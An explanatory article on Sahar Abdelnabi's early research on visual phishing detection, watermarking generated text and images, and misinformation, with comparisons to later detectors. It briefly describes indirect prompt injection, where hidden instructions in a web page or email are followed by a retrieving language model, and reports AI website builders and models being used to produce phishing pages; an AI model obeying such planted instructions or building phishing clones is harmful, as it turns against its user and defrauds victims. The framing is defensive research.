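# Sahar Abdelnabi's early research on phishing detection, watermarking and misinformation

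## Abdelnabi's doctoral research and the AI concerns of its time

Sahar Abdelnabi is a computer scientist who works on the security and safety of AI systems. Her best-known paper, written with Kai Greshake and others in 2023, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a language model that retrieves the text follows them as if its user had typed them. Most of her doctoral research came earlier and dealt with phishing websites, machine-generated text and images, and misinformation.

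Abdelnabi began her doctorate in 2019 at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. According to her website, she joined Microsoft as an AI security researcher in February 2024 and defended her thesis that December. She now leads a research group in Tübingen on safe and secure AI agents, with posts at the ELLIS Institute there and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

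### Five papers in three years

The earliest paper is *VisualPhishNet* (2019), by Abdelnabi, Katharina Krombholz and Fritz. It presents a detector that recognises phishing pages by their appearance. These pages imitate a trusted website to steal what visitors type. Two papers on provenance (where a text or image came from) followed in the summer of 2020. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) gives image generators a hidden code that reappears in their output. Ning Yu and Vladislav Skripniuk led that work, with Abdelnabi and Fritz as co-authors. Abdelnabi and Fritz then did something comparable for text in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020).

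She then turned to misinformation that can be made without AI. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) used evidence from the web to detect real photographs with false captions. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) instead attacked automated fact-checkers by tampering with the evidence they use.

| Paper | First posted | Published |
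| --- | --- | --- |
| *VisualPhishNet* | September 2019 | CCS 2020 |
| *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* | July 2020 | ICCV 2021 |
| *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* | September 2020 | IEEE S&P 2021 |
| Out-of-context images (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | late 2021 | CVPR 2022 |
| *Fact-Saboteurs* | September 2022 | USENIX Security 2023 |

CCS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security are computer security conferences, and ICCV and CVPR are computer vision conferences. The posting dates better indicate what the authors could have known. All five dates are before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but well after the first language models that could write a passable news story.

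In her thesis, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Machine Learning*, Abdelnabi (2024) shares credit for this work with Fritz. According to the thesis, Fritz had the initial idea of watermarking generated text, and they developed the idea of checking images against the web together. The attack on fact-checkers was Abdelnabi's idea, which Fritz helped turn into a taxonomy.

### GPT-2, Grover and GPT-3

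In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it in full. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company was concerned people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI first released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt.

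The staged release of GPT-2 had debatable benefits. Students in Munich and at Brown University rebuilt the model. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, decided not to publish his version, but the Brown group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer worked, since anyone motivated enough could replicate the results. However, they had monitored online forums for months and found discussion of misuse but hardly any attempts at it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release still had advocates years later. It also describes a less successful case, in which the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker first offered hosted access.

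Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took nearly the opposite position on release. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they built a fake-news generator, Grover, to study the threat. Grover generates an article to match a headline, a date and the web domain of a news outlet. Paid raters scored articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale, giving propaganda written by people an average of 2.19 and Grover's rewritten versions of it 2.42. The largest Grover cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to collect the news articles.

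Zellers and colleagues wanted generators like Grover released because Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. It distinguished them from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. OpenAI's team saw the benefit but objected that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable.

In the detection tests, the side with the larger model had the advantage. Against articles from the largest Grover, a detector built on the largest model scored 91.6%, one built on the middle-sized model 79.5%, and one built on the smallest 71.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors also needed sample articles from the generator they were tested against. A detector that had seen only a few scored close to chance, but adding articles by a smaller Grover raised its score to about 78%.

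OpenAI found the same trend with GPT-2. A simple detector based on single words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on the smallest version and 74% on the largest. A larger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest version, so detection had not failed in 2019. But its accuracy depended on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word from the probabilities the model assigns. When OpenAI trained the detector on text from one rule and tested it on text from another, accuracy fell to about 50% in the worst pairings.

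People could not reliably spot machine-generated text either. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019) found that the sampling methods then popular had improved mostly at fooling humans, and left statistical anomalies that software could detect. Even passages several sentences long fooled expert raters more than 30% of the time.

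In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, only through an API. Customers' programs sent text to OpenAI's servers and got the model's output back, but customers could not download the model. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale would be a substantial threat, because it would let unskilled people do what had previously required skill. But the API also helped defenders, because all of the model's output passed through OpenAI's servers before reaching customers.

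### The case for marking text at the source

Abdelnabi and Fritz built on that convenience. In 2020 they reasoned that detectors depend on differences between human and machine writing, which the people who build generators are working to remove. Larger models, models that do not write from left to right, or better sampling might remove them. A detector that works today may therefore not work next year.

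They proposed that the owner of a text service hide a watermark, a short string of bits, in whatever the service returns. A news platform with a copy of the matching decoder can then check submitted articles for the watermark. Different customers can have different strings, so a match can also point to the customer whose access produced the text.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also wanted solutions in place before attacks became common. Watermarks in particular need to be adopted early, because once unmarked text is in circulation, its maker cannot go back and mark every copy. Fritz made the group's case to a wider public in August 2021, in Theobald (2021), *The battle for the credibility of our data*, an article for CISPA's website. He said he expected deepfakes to fool AI detectors before long, and called for "the shift from passive to active defense mechanisms". He acknowledged that his team could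 not guarantee security and could say only that its marks could withstand current attacks.

Solaiman and colleagues, working outside CISPA, had also written that methods that look only at content must eventually fall short as generators approach the real distribution of human text. They had more hope for metadata, such as how quickly someone wrote a text or how many accounts share an internet address. One can think of a watermark as metadata carried inside the text, which helps when a platform knows little about an article's sender.

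But the plan works only when people use a service whose owner takes part. Based on the Grover figures, a determined group could train its own news generator for about $35,000, and nothing would oblige that group to mark its output. The image work partly closes this gap, because the inventors of an image generator can choose to build the fingerprint into the model before they publish it.

Abdelnabi later used the word "context" to connect the papers. In her thesis, it means facts about a piece of information, such as who wrote it or where an event took place, that change how people interpret it when someone removes or adds them. A watermark restores the missing author, and searching for a photograph's earlier appearances restores the missing place and event. In her *Research Statement*, written after she had moved to Microsoft, she also treats the trustworthiness of sources as a context problem,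 so the idea also covers the attacks on fact-checkers and, later, prompt injection.

This work probably looks more unified in hindsight than it was at the time. In 2020 she and Fritz based their argument on concerns about misuse and provenance. When she appeared on CISPA's podcast in February 2022, the subject was still how to keep real things distinguishable from fakes, going by the episode description in Theobald (2022), *Deepfakes and Fingerprinting with Sahar Abdelnabi*. The phishing detector fits less well. It grew out of a master's thesis, the doctoral thesis lists it only among her further contributions, and the research statement leaves it out. Like the rest of the work, though, it deals with an opponent who adapts, and she and her co-authors also worried about an arms race between attackers and defenders.

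### Measures and attackers

A handful of technical terms recur in the experiments. An *embedding* is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. Suppose a network turns a screenshot of a bank's login page into (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), a phishing copy into (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and a newspaper's front page into (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The straight-line distance from the bank's page to the copy is about 0.14, and to the newspaper 1.2. A program can therefore flag the copy as suspiciously close to the bank without comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel. (Real embeddings have many more than three numbers.)

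The *true positive rate* is the share of bad items that a detector catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. If a detector checks 10 phishing pages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and flags 9 of the phishing pages and 50 of the legitimate ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Even with these rates, 50 of its 59 alarms are false. Detectors of generated text can wrongly flag people's own writing, and *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) warns that this can seriously harm the writers.

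Most detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as bad. A lower threshold catches more bad items but raises more false alarms. The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The *area under the curve* summarizes the plot as one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random scores. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (ties count half). If two phishing pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two legitimate pages score 0.6 and 0.1, the phishing page scores higher in three of the four phishing-legitimate pairs, so the area is 0.75. The area is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many false alarms a given threshold would cause in practice.

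A *black-box* attacker can only use a system, while a *white-box* attacker also has its internal parameters. Suppose someone uses a watermarked writing service to produce fake articles and wants to remove the watermark. With black-box access, they can change some words at random, which might not work. With white-box access to the decoder, they can compute which changes would disrupt detection most and keep editing until the decoder no longer finds the watermark. Abdelnabi and Fritz designed their text watermark mainly against a black-box attacker, who might know the method and its training data but does not have the trained model. That is a fair assumption for a model behind an API, but it is much harder to justify once people can download the model and run it themselves.

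### Three questions for each paper

Each paper can be judged by whether it identified a threat early, whether it proposed the kind of defence that others later adopted, and whether its own method lasted. A paper can do well on one of these and badly on another, because a researcher may see a danger years ahead and still build a defence that the next generation of models makes useless.

In 2019, more than a year before the watermarking paper, OpenAI and the Grover team were already warning about machine-written fake news, so Abdelnabi and Fritz deserve little credit for spotting that danger. Abdelnabi claims instead that she and her co-authors were the first to call on the makers of generative models to watermark their output. Being first would not mean that the watermark they built in 2020 was any good.

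## 2019 to 2020: detecting phishing pages by their appearance

Phishing was already an old problem when Abdelnabi started her doctorate. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an international association, counted 266,387 phishing attempts in the third quarter of 2019, the highest level since 2016. Browsers relied mostly on blocklists of addresses that someone had already reported. Blocklists don't protect the first people who visit a new phishing page, and phishers can delay the listing by showing scanners a harmless page. Other detectors looked for suspicious features in a page's address or code, but those features change. For example, a missing encryption certificate was a good clue until more than two-thirds of phishing sites had certificates.

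Phishers cannot easily avoid looking like the site they imitate, so since the mid-2000s researchers had built detectors around a trusted list of legitimate websites whose appearance the detector has stored. If a page looks like a site on the list but has a different domain, it is probably phishing. The early lists were short, often between 4 and 14 websites, and the detectors compared a phishing page with the exact page it copied. A phisher could evade them by copying a different page of the same site or by changing the background picture. Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz designed *VisualPhishNet* to recognise that a page looks like PayPal even if it doesn't closely match any page PayPal has published.

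### A dataset without duplicates

They first needed better data, so they saved screenshots of 10,250 pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing pages. Many showed the same design at different addresses. After removing duplicates and broken pages by hand, they had 1,195 distinct pages that imitated 155 websites. Removing duplicates matters because a detector can memorize a picture in training and recognize it in the test. Duplicates would also make a popular design count hundreds of times in the final score.

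For the trusted list, they followed the links on the homepages of those 155 websites and saved 9,363 screenshots. Many of the phishing pages have no matching original among these screenshots, which makes the test harder and more realistic. They also collected 683 screenshots of legitimate pages from other websites, including many banks and login forms, so that a detector couldn't score well by treating every login form as phishing.

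Abdelnabi and colleagues chose the 155 websites from those that phishers had already attacked, so the list may have benefited from hindsight. They also tested public rankings of popular websites as an alternative and found that these would have covered about 88% of the phishing pages.

### From screenshot to verdict

When someone opens a page, VisualPhishNet first checks the address. If the domain belongs to a site on the trusted list, the program treats the page as genuine and stops, since a page on paypal.com should look like PayPal. Otherwise it takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a neural network.

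The network is a modified VGG16, a standard image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Abdelnabi and her co-authors replaced its final layers with a layer of 512 filters, each of which responds to a visual pattern. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image, so a logo can affect the result wherever it appears on the page. These 512 responses form the embedding.

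The program then finds the stored screenshot whose embedding is closest to this one. If the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold (about 8 in the paper), it flags the page as phishing and names the website that the page seems to imitate. Otherwise, it lets the page through. This took about 1.1 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

The training aims to bring pages from the same website close together. It uses triplets of screenshots: an anchor, a positive from the same website, and a negative from a different one. For each triplet the training computes a loss, a number that it tries to make as small as possible:

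loss = max(d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + margin, 0)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and the margin is 2.2. Suppose the anchor and the positive are two PayPal pages with a squared distance of 3, and the negative is a bank's page at a squared distance of 4 from the anchor. The bank's page is farther away, but by less than the margin. The loss is 3 − 4 + 2.2 = 1.2, so training adjusts the network to pull the PayPal pages together and push the bank's page away. Once the squared distances are 2 and 5, the expression inside the brackets is −0.8, so the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer changes the network.

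The network soon learns to separate the pages in most random triplets, because a PayPal login form and a newspaper's front page are easy to tell apart. A second training stage therefore looks for harder examples. For one random screenshot from each website, it finds the page from the same website that the network places farthest away and the page from a different website that it places nearest. It trains on these examples, looks for new ones, and repeats. The second stage raised the share of phishing pages matched to the right website from 75% to 81%.

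### What the tests showed

The other methods did much worse on the same pages. VGG16 without the extra training matched 51% of them correctly, and ORB, an older method that compares distinctive points in two images, matched 25%. VisualPhishNet was also better at separating phishing from legitimate pages, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.988, compared with 0.813 for the untuned VGG16.

These results depend partly on the phishing pages used in training. Abdelnabi and her co-authors trained on 40% of the phishing pages and tested on the other 60%. When they trained on only 20%, correct matches fell from 81% to 74%, although the area under the ROC curve stayed about the same. The paper's title describes the detection as "zero-day", meaning that it catches attacks nobody has seen before. The individual test pages fit that description, but the network had seen other phishing pages aimed at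 some of the same websites.

A later test partly addresses this concern. After finishing the model, the researchers collected 955 new phishing pages aimed at websites on the trusted list, using a different browser and screen size. Without retraining, VisualPhishNet matched 93% of them to the right website, while the untuned VGG16 matched 66%. Both did better than before because the original test set was harder and included many crude imitations. Those imitations may not matter much in practice, since such pages were rated trustworthy in only 3% of responses to an online survey, compared with 65% for closer copies.

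They also tried to fool the detector. Mild blurring, noise, shifts and changes of brightness reduced correct matches by at most 4.3%, and stronger versions by at most 6.7%. (These are relative drops, so a 10% drop would take 81% down to about 73%.) A white-box attacker making small changes to the pixels cut correct matches by 10.5% when the changes were barely visible and by 22.8% when they were slightly visible. Retraining the network on examples of the attack reduced these drops to 2.5% and 9.8%. This is encouraging but not strong evidence of security, because the retrained network faced the same kind of attack it had trained on, and a real attacker could try another.

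### Why most alarms would be false

At the threshold Abdelnabi and her co-authors suggest, VisualPhishNet catches about 93% of phishing pages and wrongly flags about 4% of legitimate ones. (It also matched about 93% of the 955 later pages correctly, but that is a separate measure.) Because almost all the pages people visit are legitimate, a 4% error rate would still produce many false alarms.

Suppose 1 page in 1,000 is phishing, and the detector checks 100,000 pages. It catches 93 of the 100 phishing pages, but it also flags 4% of the 99,900 legitimate pages, which is 3,996 false alarms. Only 93 of its 4,089 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. People who see 43 false alarms for each real one will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

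In response, *VisualPhishNet* suggests combining the method with a list of allowed domains, so that the detector never examines well-known legitimate websites, and running the check only when someone is about to submit information. An allow-list could help a lot. If it covered 95% of the legitimate pages in the example, and the error rate on the rest stayed at 4%, there would be about 200 false alarms, and roughly a third of all alarms would be correct. But an allow-list does little for small or new websites, about which a browser has the least other information.

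Liu, Lin and colleagues later ran several detectors for two months on websites that had just received security certificates (*Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, 2022). VisualPhishNet flagged 614,245 pages as phishing. Human reviewers checked the 1,000 pages flagged with the highest confidence and found that 15 were phishing.

### How it compared with later detectors

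The next detectors compared logos. In *Phishpedia*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued that a whole screenshot contains too much that is unrelated to a company's identity, and that a phishing page without a logo is unlikely to fool anyone. In a sample of 5,000 phishing pages, 98.6% had a logo. Their system, also called Phishpedia, finds the main logo on a page, compares it with stored logos and then checks the domain.

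Phishpedia did not test VisualPhishNet, but it did try triplet loss on logos, which reduced the share of phishing pages it caught from 89% to 79%. The paper's explanation is that one company's logos can look very different from each other, and a network trained to treat them as similar also starts to confuse the logos of different companies. The same could happen with whole pages, which vary even more, although VisualPhishNet's tests show that triplet training was much better than no training.

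Liu and colleagues tested VisualPhishNet against Phishpedia and their own system, PhishIntention. Like Phishpedia, PhishIntention matches logos, but it raises an alarm only if the page asks for login details or links to a page that does. On a test set with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate pages, VisualPhishNet caught 55% of the phishing pages, and 85% of its alarms were right. It wrongly matched AT&T's login page to PayPal's because the layouts were similar, and it missed a page with PayPal's branding but an unfamiliar layout.

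*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison. They retrained or updated seven detectors so that all stored the same brands, then tested most of them on 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. VisualPhishNet detected about 40% of the pages. It detected a similar share of the pages that imitated brands it had stored, but identified the right brand for only about 26% of those pages.

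| Test | VisualPhishNet | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing pages caught, Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Real phishing among the top 1,000 alarms, Liu and colleagues | 15 | 686 | 938 |
| Phishing pages caught, Ji and colleagues (updated brand list) | 41.3% | 70.5% | 52.7% |
| Legitimate pages flagged, Ji and colleagues | 13.5% | 16.2% | 0% |

The threshold may explain part of VisualPhishNet's low score. Ji and colleagues set it at 1, while the original paper used about 8, but the two numbers may not be comparable because Ji and colleagues had retrained the network. The missed pages they examined all had distances between 1 and 2, so a higher threshold would have caught more. But it would also have flagged more legitimate pages, and the 13.5% already flagged was far too many. If 1 page in 1,000 were phishing, only about 3 alarms in 1,000 would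 be correct.

VisualPhishNet did no worse when the test included brands missing from its list, which Ji and colleagues see as an advantage of comparing whole screenshots. This advantage is weaker than it seems, because the detector can only flag a page imitating an unlisted brand by matching it to the wrong company, so it caught some of the pages in that test by luck.

VisualPhishNet is more resistant to altered logos than Phishpedia, which relies on logo matching. When Ji and colleagues removed the logos from screenshots of real websites, the share that VisualPhishNet flagged hardly changed, from 27% to 25%. Phishpedia's share, with fake addresses attached to the screenshots, fell from 68% to 11%. Logo matching is the better method overall, but phishers can defeat it by removing or changing the logo.

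### Language models that read screenshots

By 2025 researchers were giving page screenshots to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The basic method was still to identify the company a page appears to belong to and then check the domain. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an intermediate design, KnowPhish, which automatically builds a large collection of brand information and adds a language model that looks for brand names in a page's code and address.

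In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Google's Gemini identified the imitated brand on 94.5% of phishing pages from the screenshot and address, OpenAI's GPT on 93.8%, and Meta's Llama on only 59.7%. Gemini scored 94.4% from the screenshot alone, so nearly all the useful information was in the page's appearance. These figures come from different pages than VisualPhishNet's 81%, and they do not measure false alarms. Still, a general model that recognises thousands of companies has an advantage over a network that must store screenshots of each one and may need retraining when a website changes its design.

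The newest systems go further and let the model act as an agent. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), for example, presents a multimodal agent with a memory. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) argues that detectors of this family are the most accurate but have become too slow and expensive for large-scale use in real time. Language models also bring a new weakness, indirect prompt injection, which *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) studies in phishing detectors.

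### Phishing pages built with AI

In the main text of their paper, Abdelnabi and her co-authors attribute the growth of phishing to kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake websites. They do not discuss generative AI there or predict that it would be used to build phishing pages.

By 2025 security companies were finding such pages in real attacks. Okta, which sells login services, reported that attackers had used v0, a tool that builds websites from written instructions, to make phishing pages. In May 2025 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing landing pages made with another AI website builder. Proofpoint, an email security company, found criminals using the AI builder Lovable to create or clone the websites of well-known brands. According to TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack*, Proofpoint had seen "tens of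 thousands" of Lovable addresses in malicious campaigns since February 2025, a figure that includes malware and fraud as well as phishing.

Phishing kits now include AI too. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes one called BlueKit, which offers convincing fake login pages. *PhishGen* (2026) found that commercial language models made the best-looking copies of real websites. Models without safety restrictions completed the task more often, but their pages looked worse. Openly asking for a phishing page made almost no difference to the results.

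If AI tools make every phishing page a careful copy, that should help detectors that go by appearance in one way, because careful copies are easier to match. VisualPhishNet made most of its wrong matches on crude imitations of companies such as Facebook and Microsoft, and fewer on the careful copies of bank websites. Even a careful copy still has the wrong domain.

But an attacker can use the same tools to make pages that look professional without closely copying anything. VisualPhishNet relies on the assumption that phishers lose victims when their pages stray too far from the original. The survey supported this, but the unfamiliar pages in it were also badly made. An AI tool could combine PayPal's name and colours with a polished layout that PayPal has never used. Many visitors would probably trust the page, because few people remember exactly what a login page looks like. A detector that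 searches for the nearest stored screenshot, however, might find nothing close. A multimodal model that can read the name on the page should detect such pages more reliably.

Attackers can also hide the fake login page from the detector. The landing pages that Unit 42 found only linked to the sites that stole passwords, and some of the Lovable sites put the page behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. PhishIntention can follow links, and found 138 of its 1,942 real phishing pages that way, but a CAPTCHA can stop it.

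The trusted list could also become less effective if phishing pages get easier to make. In Lin and colleagues' data, the 100 most imitated brands accounted for 95.8% of phishing pages, so a short list was enough. They reasoned that phishing is profitable only when the target is large and well known. That may stop being true if a convincing copy of a small local bank's website takes a few minutes to make, and a detector with a fixed list would then miss more attacks.

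## 2020 to 2021: watermarking generated text and images

A detector can recognize a phishing page by its resemblance to the website it imitates, but it has no original to compare with a machine-written news article. In 2020, Abdelnabi and Fritz proposed that the owner of a text service add a watermark for detectors to look for. Their Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT) hides a message in a finished passage by changing a few small words.

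### Three networks trained together

AWT consists of three transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The first takes a passage of about 80 words and a 4-bit message (four zeros or ones, so 16 possible messages) and rewrites the passage with slight changes. The second receives only the rewritten passage and predicts the 4 bits. The third, the discriminator, classifies passages as rewritten or original.

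Earlier text watermarks relied on hand-written rules, such as lists of synonyms. AWT needs no rules and no examples of watermarked text, because the networks learn which words to change by reducing three losses:

- The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is high when the rewritten passage departs from the original.
- The message loss, L_m, is high when the second network gets the bits wrong.
- The adversarial loss, L_A, is high when the discriminator recognises the passage as rewritten.

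Training minimises their weighted sum:

L₁ = w_A L_A + w_rec L_rec + w_m L_m

The losses conflict, since a perfect copy of the passage carries no message. Abdelnabi and Fritz gave the message loss about five times the weight of the others, because otherwise the first network learned to copy the text without encoding the message. The discriminator trains at the same time on its own loss, so the rewriting network trains against an opponent that keeps improving.

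Text is harder to watermark this way than images because choosing a word is all or nothing. Training adjusts the networks' parameters by tracing errors back through them, and errors can't be traced back through such a choice. AWT therefore uses a smooth approximation of the choice (Gumbel-softmax) at this step, so that errors in reading the watermark's bits can still be used to train the network that embeds them.

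After this first stage the rewritten text was often ungrammatical, so a second stage adds two more losses:

L₂ = L₁ + w_sem L_sem + w_LM L_LM

L_sem is the distance between the embeddings of the original and rewritten passages, and it rises when the meaning changes. L_LM is high when a separate language model assigns the new wording a low probability.

When this works, the change is barely noticeable. In one example, "the ancient city is built from limestone" became "built with limestone". In a failed case, "who has been in office since 2009" became "who has were in office since 2009".

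### Accuracy against quality

With one rewrite per passage, AWT's decoder recovered 97% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. To get better prose, Abdelnabi and Fritz also had AWT produce 20 rewrites of each passage and kept the one with the highest probability under the language model. Accuracy then fell to about 86%, because the most natural rewrites tend to be closest to the original, which gives the decoder fewer changes from which to recover the bits.

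Six judges rated sentences from this second version at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.65 for untouched text. A synonym-based watermark with a similar bit accuracy scored 3.42.

The discriminator was essential for secrecy. Without it, the network hid its message by replacing "the" with rare words, producing phrases such as "He was appointed Bunbury commanding officer". A classifier trained to spot watermarked passages scored an F1 of 0.89 on this version and 0.53 on the full system. F1 combines the share of watermarked passages caught with the share of flagged passages that are in fact watermarked, and about 0.5 is chance here. The two versions also differ in the second training stage and the choice among 20 rewrites, but adding the discriminator alone lowered the score to 0.65, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

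All these tests used Wikipedia text written by people. Abdelnabi and Fritz reasoned that the source of the text should not matter because AWT works on any finished text. That is plausible, but they proposed AWT as a defence against machine-written news and did not test it on any.

They tried several ways to remove the watermark. Randomly deleting words or replacing them with synonyms, up to a fifth of the text, reduced bit accuracy by at most 6.5%. A better-informed attacker could train a separate copy of AWT and use it to write a second watermark over the first. This lowered bit accuracy to about 85% but noticeably changed the text's meaning. Training a network to undo the copy's changes worked about as well (86%) and did less harm to the text. An attacker with the original model could reduce accuracy almost to chance. All the attacks that used AWT or a copy of it were tested on the version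 that starts with 97% bit accuracy. The version that produces better text starts at 86%, which is already closer to chance.

### How much text a match needs

Four bits prove very little, since a random message matches all four once in 16 tries. AWT therefore splits an article into 80-word segments and joins their messages into one longer mark. If the text has no watermark, each decoded bit has a 50% chance of matching, so the probability of at least k matches among n bits is:

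P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.5ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. A 400-word article has 5 segments and carries 20 bits. There are 1,140 ways to match exactly 17 of them, 190 to match 18, 20 to match 19 and 1 to match all 20. At least 17 bits therefore match in 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible results, a probability of 0.0013.

A lower threshold finds more of the watermarked articles but produces more false matches. The last column below assumes that the decoder reads each bit correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others.

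| Article | Bits that must match | Probability by chance | False matches when checking 1,000 marks | Watermarked articles found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 words | 17 of 20 | 0.0013 | 1.3 | 70% |
| 400 words | 16 of 20 | 0.0059 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 800 words | 32 of 40 | 0.00009 | 0.09 | 90% |

Checking an article against one known mark is fairly reliable at these thresholds, but tracing it to a customer is much harder. If a service has given 1,000 customers a mark each, and a news platform checks an unmarked 400-word article against all of them at the 16-bit threshold, about six customers will match by chance. Doubling the article's length nearly removes the problem. Abdelnabi and Fritz accepted that their method suited long articles and not tweets, where a mark long enough to verify would badly damage the text.

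### Fingerprints in image generators

An image has far more room for a hidden message than a text does. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* uses 100-bit codes and puts them in the training images rather than the generated ones. Yu, Skripniuk, Abdelnabi and Fritz first trained one network to hide a code in a picture and another to read it. They then hid the same code in every image of a training set and trained an ordinary image generator on the result. The code reappeared in the generator's images, although they had not changed the generator or its training method.

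Two older techniques for hiding the code, which alter the data inside a JPEG file, failed. The decoder recovered only 51% and 53% of the bits from generated images, about the same as chance. Codes hidden by a neural network survived, probably because image generators learn to reproduce patterns that other neural networks can detect. The decoder recovered at least 98% of those bits in every setting except one, a generator of bedroom pictures, where it recovered 93%. Image quality hardly changed.

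Even 93% is well above the threshold for a match, which the researchers set at 75 of 100 bits. An unmarked image reaches that threshold with a probability of 0.00000028, so checking 1,000 fingerprints would give about 0.0003 false matches. Fingerprints stayed above the threshold after moderate blurring, compression and cropping. In the detection tests, the method was right 100% of the time, compared with 82% to 96% for an existing detector. The comparison favors the fingerprinting method, because the existing detector has to work without any help from the images' makers.

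The fingerprint's main advantage over an ordinary image watermark is that it is learned in training as part of the generator, so users of a published generator cannot delete it as they could a separate watermarking step. Yu and his co-authors found that it also survived rounding the model's parameters and adding noise to them. Their tests of damage to the model did not include further training on unmarked images, which someone who wanted to remove the fingerprint would be more likely to try. They also tested only generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators at the time.

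### Was it the first proposal?

Abdelnabi's website describes the 2020 work as the first "to propose and call for watermarking generative AI for language and vision". The papers make narrower claims. *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* presents its system as the first trained end to end to hide data in text, and the image paper presents its method as the first proactive one for detecting and tracing deepfakes.

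The broad claim conflicts with *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, a 2011 Google paper by Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, which described a general way to watermark the output of machine-learning systems and tested it on machine translation. Google trained its translation systems on web text, and more and more of that text was itself machine-translated. For Tagalog, about half of the paired documents the researchers had collected came from pages that used translation plug-ins. They wanted to recognise their own system's output and leave it out of the training data.

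Their system already produced many candidate translations for each sentence. A secret function turned each candidate into a string of zeros and ones, and the system favoured candidates with more ones, as long as quality did not drop too much. To check a document, Google could apply the same function and count the ones. AWT uses the same binomial test, and Abdelnabi and Fritz cite the paper for it.

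Venugopal and colleagues had already proposed in 2011 that the owner of a text-producing system mark everything it produces, though theirs was a translation system, which is arguably not "generative AI", and they were worried about polluted training data, not fake news. The idea was also circulating for deepfakes by the summer of 2020. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite *Not My Deepfake* where they suggest that owners watermark their output. Other researchers had posted that paper in August, a month before theirs. The group's image paper is from July, before *Not My Deepfake*, so the group's claim is stronger for images than for text.

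Two years before ChatGPT, the group was among the first to call for watermarks in modern generative models as a defence against misuse, and probably the first to build them for both text and images.

### Marking words as the model chooses them

The text watermarks now in use are more like Google's 2011 method than AWT. They change how a language model randomly picks each next token (a word or part of a word), rather than rewriting text.

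In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a "green" list and a "red" list, then made green tokens more likely. With their usual setting, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost makes little difference.

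To check a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the test statistic for a text of T tokens is:

z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary writing should have about 100 green tokens in every 200. Watermarked passages of that length had 159.5 on average, which gives z = 59.5 / 7.07 = 8.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000, and detected 98.4% of watermarked passages. AWT would have only 8 bits to check in 160 words, and one in 256 unmarked texts would match all 8 by chance.

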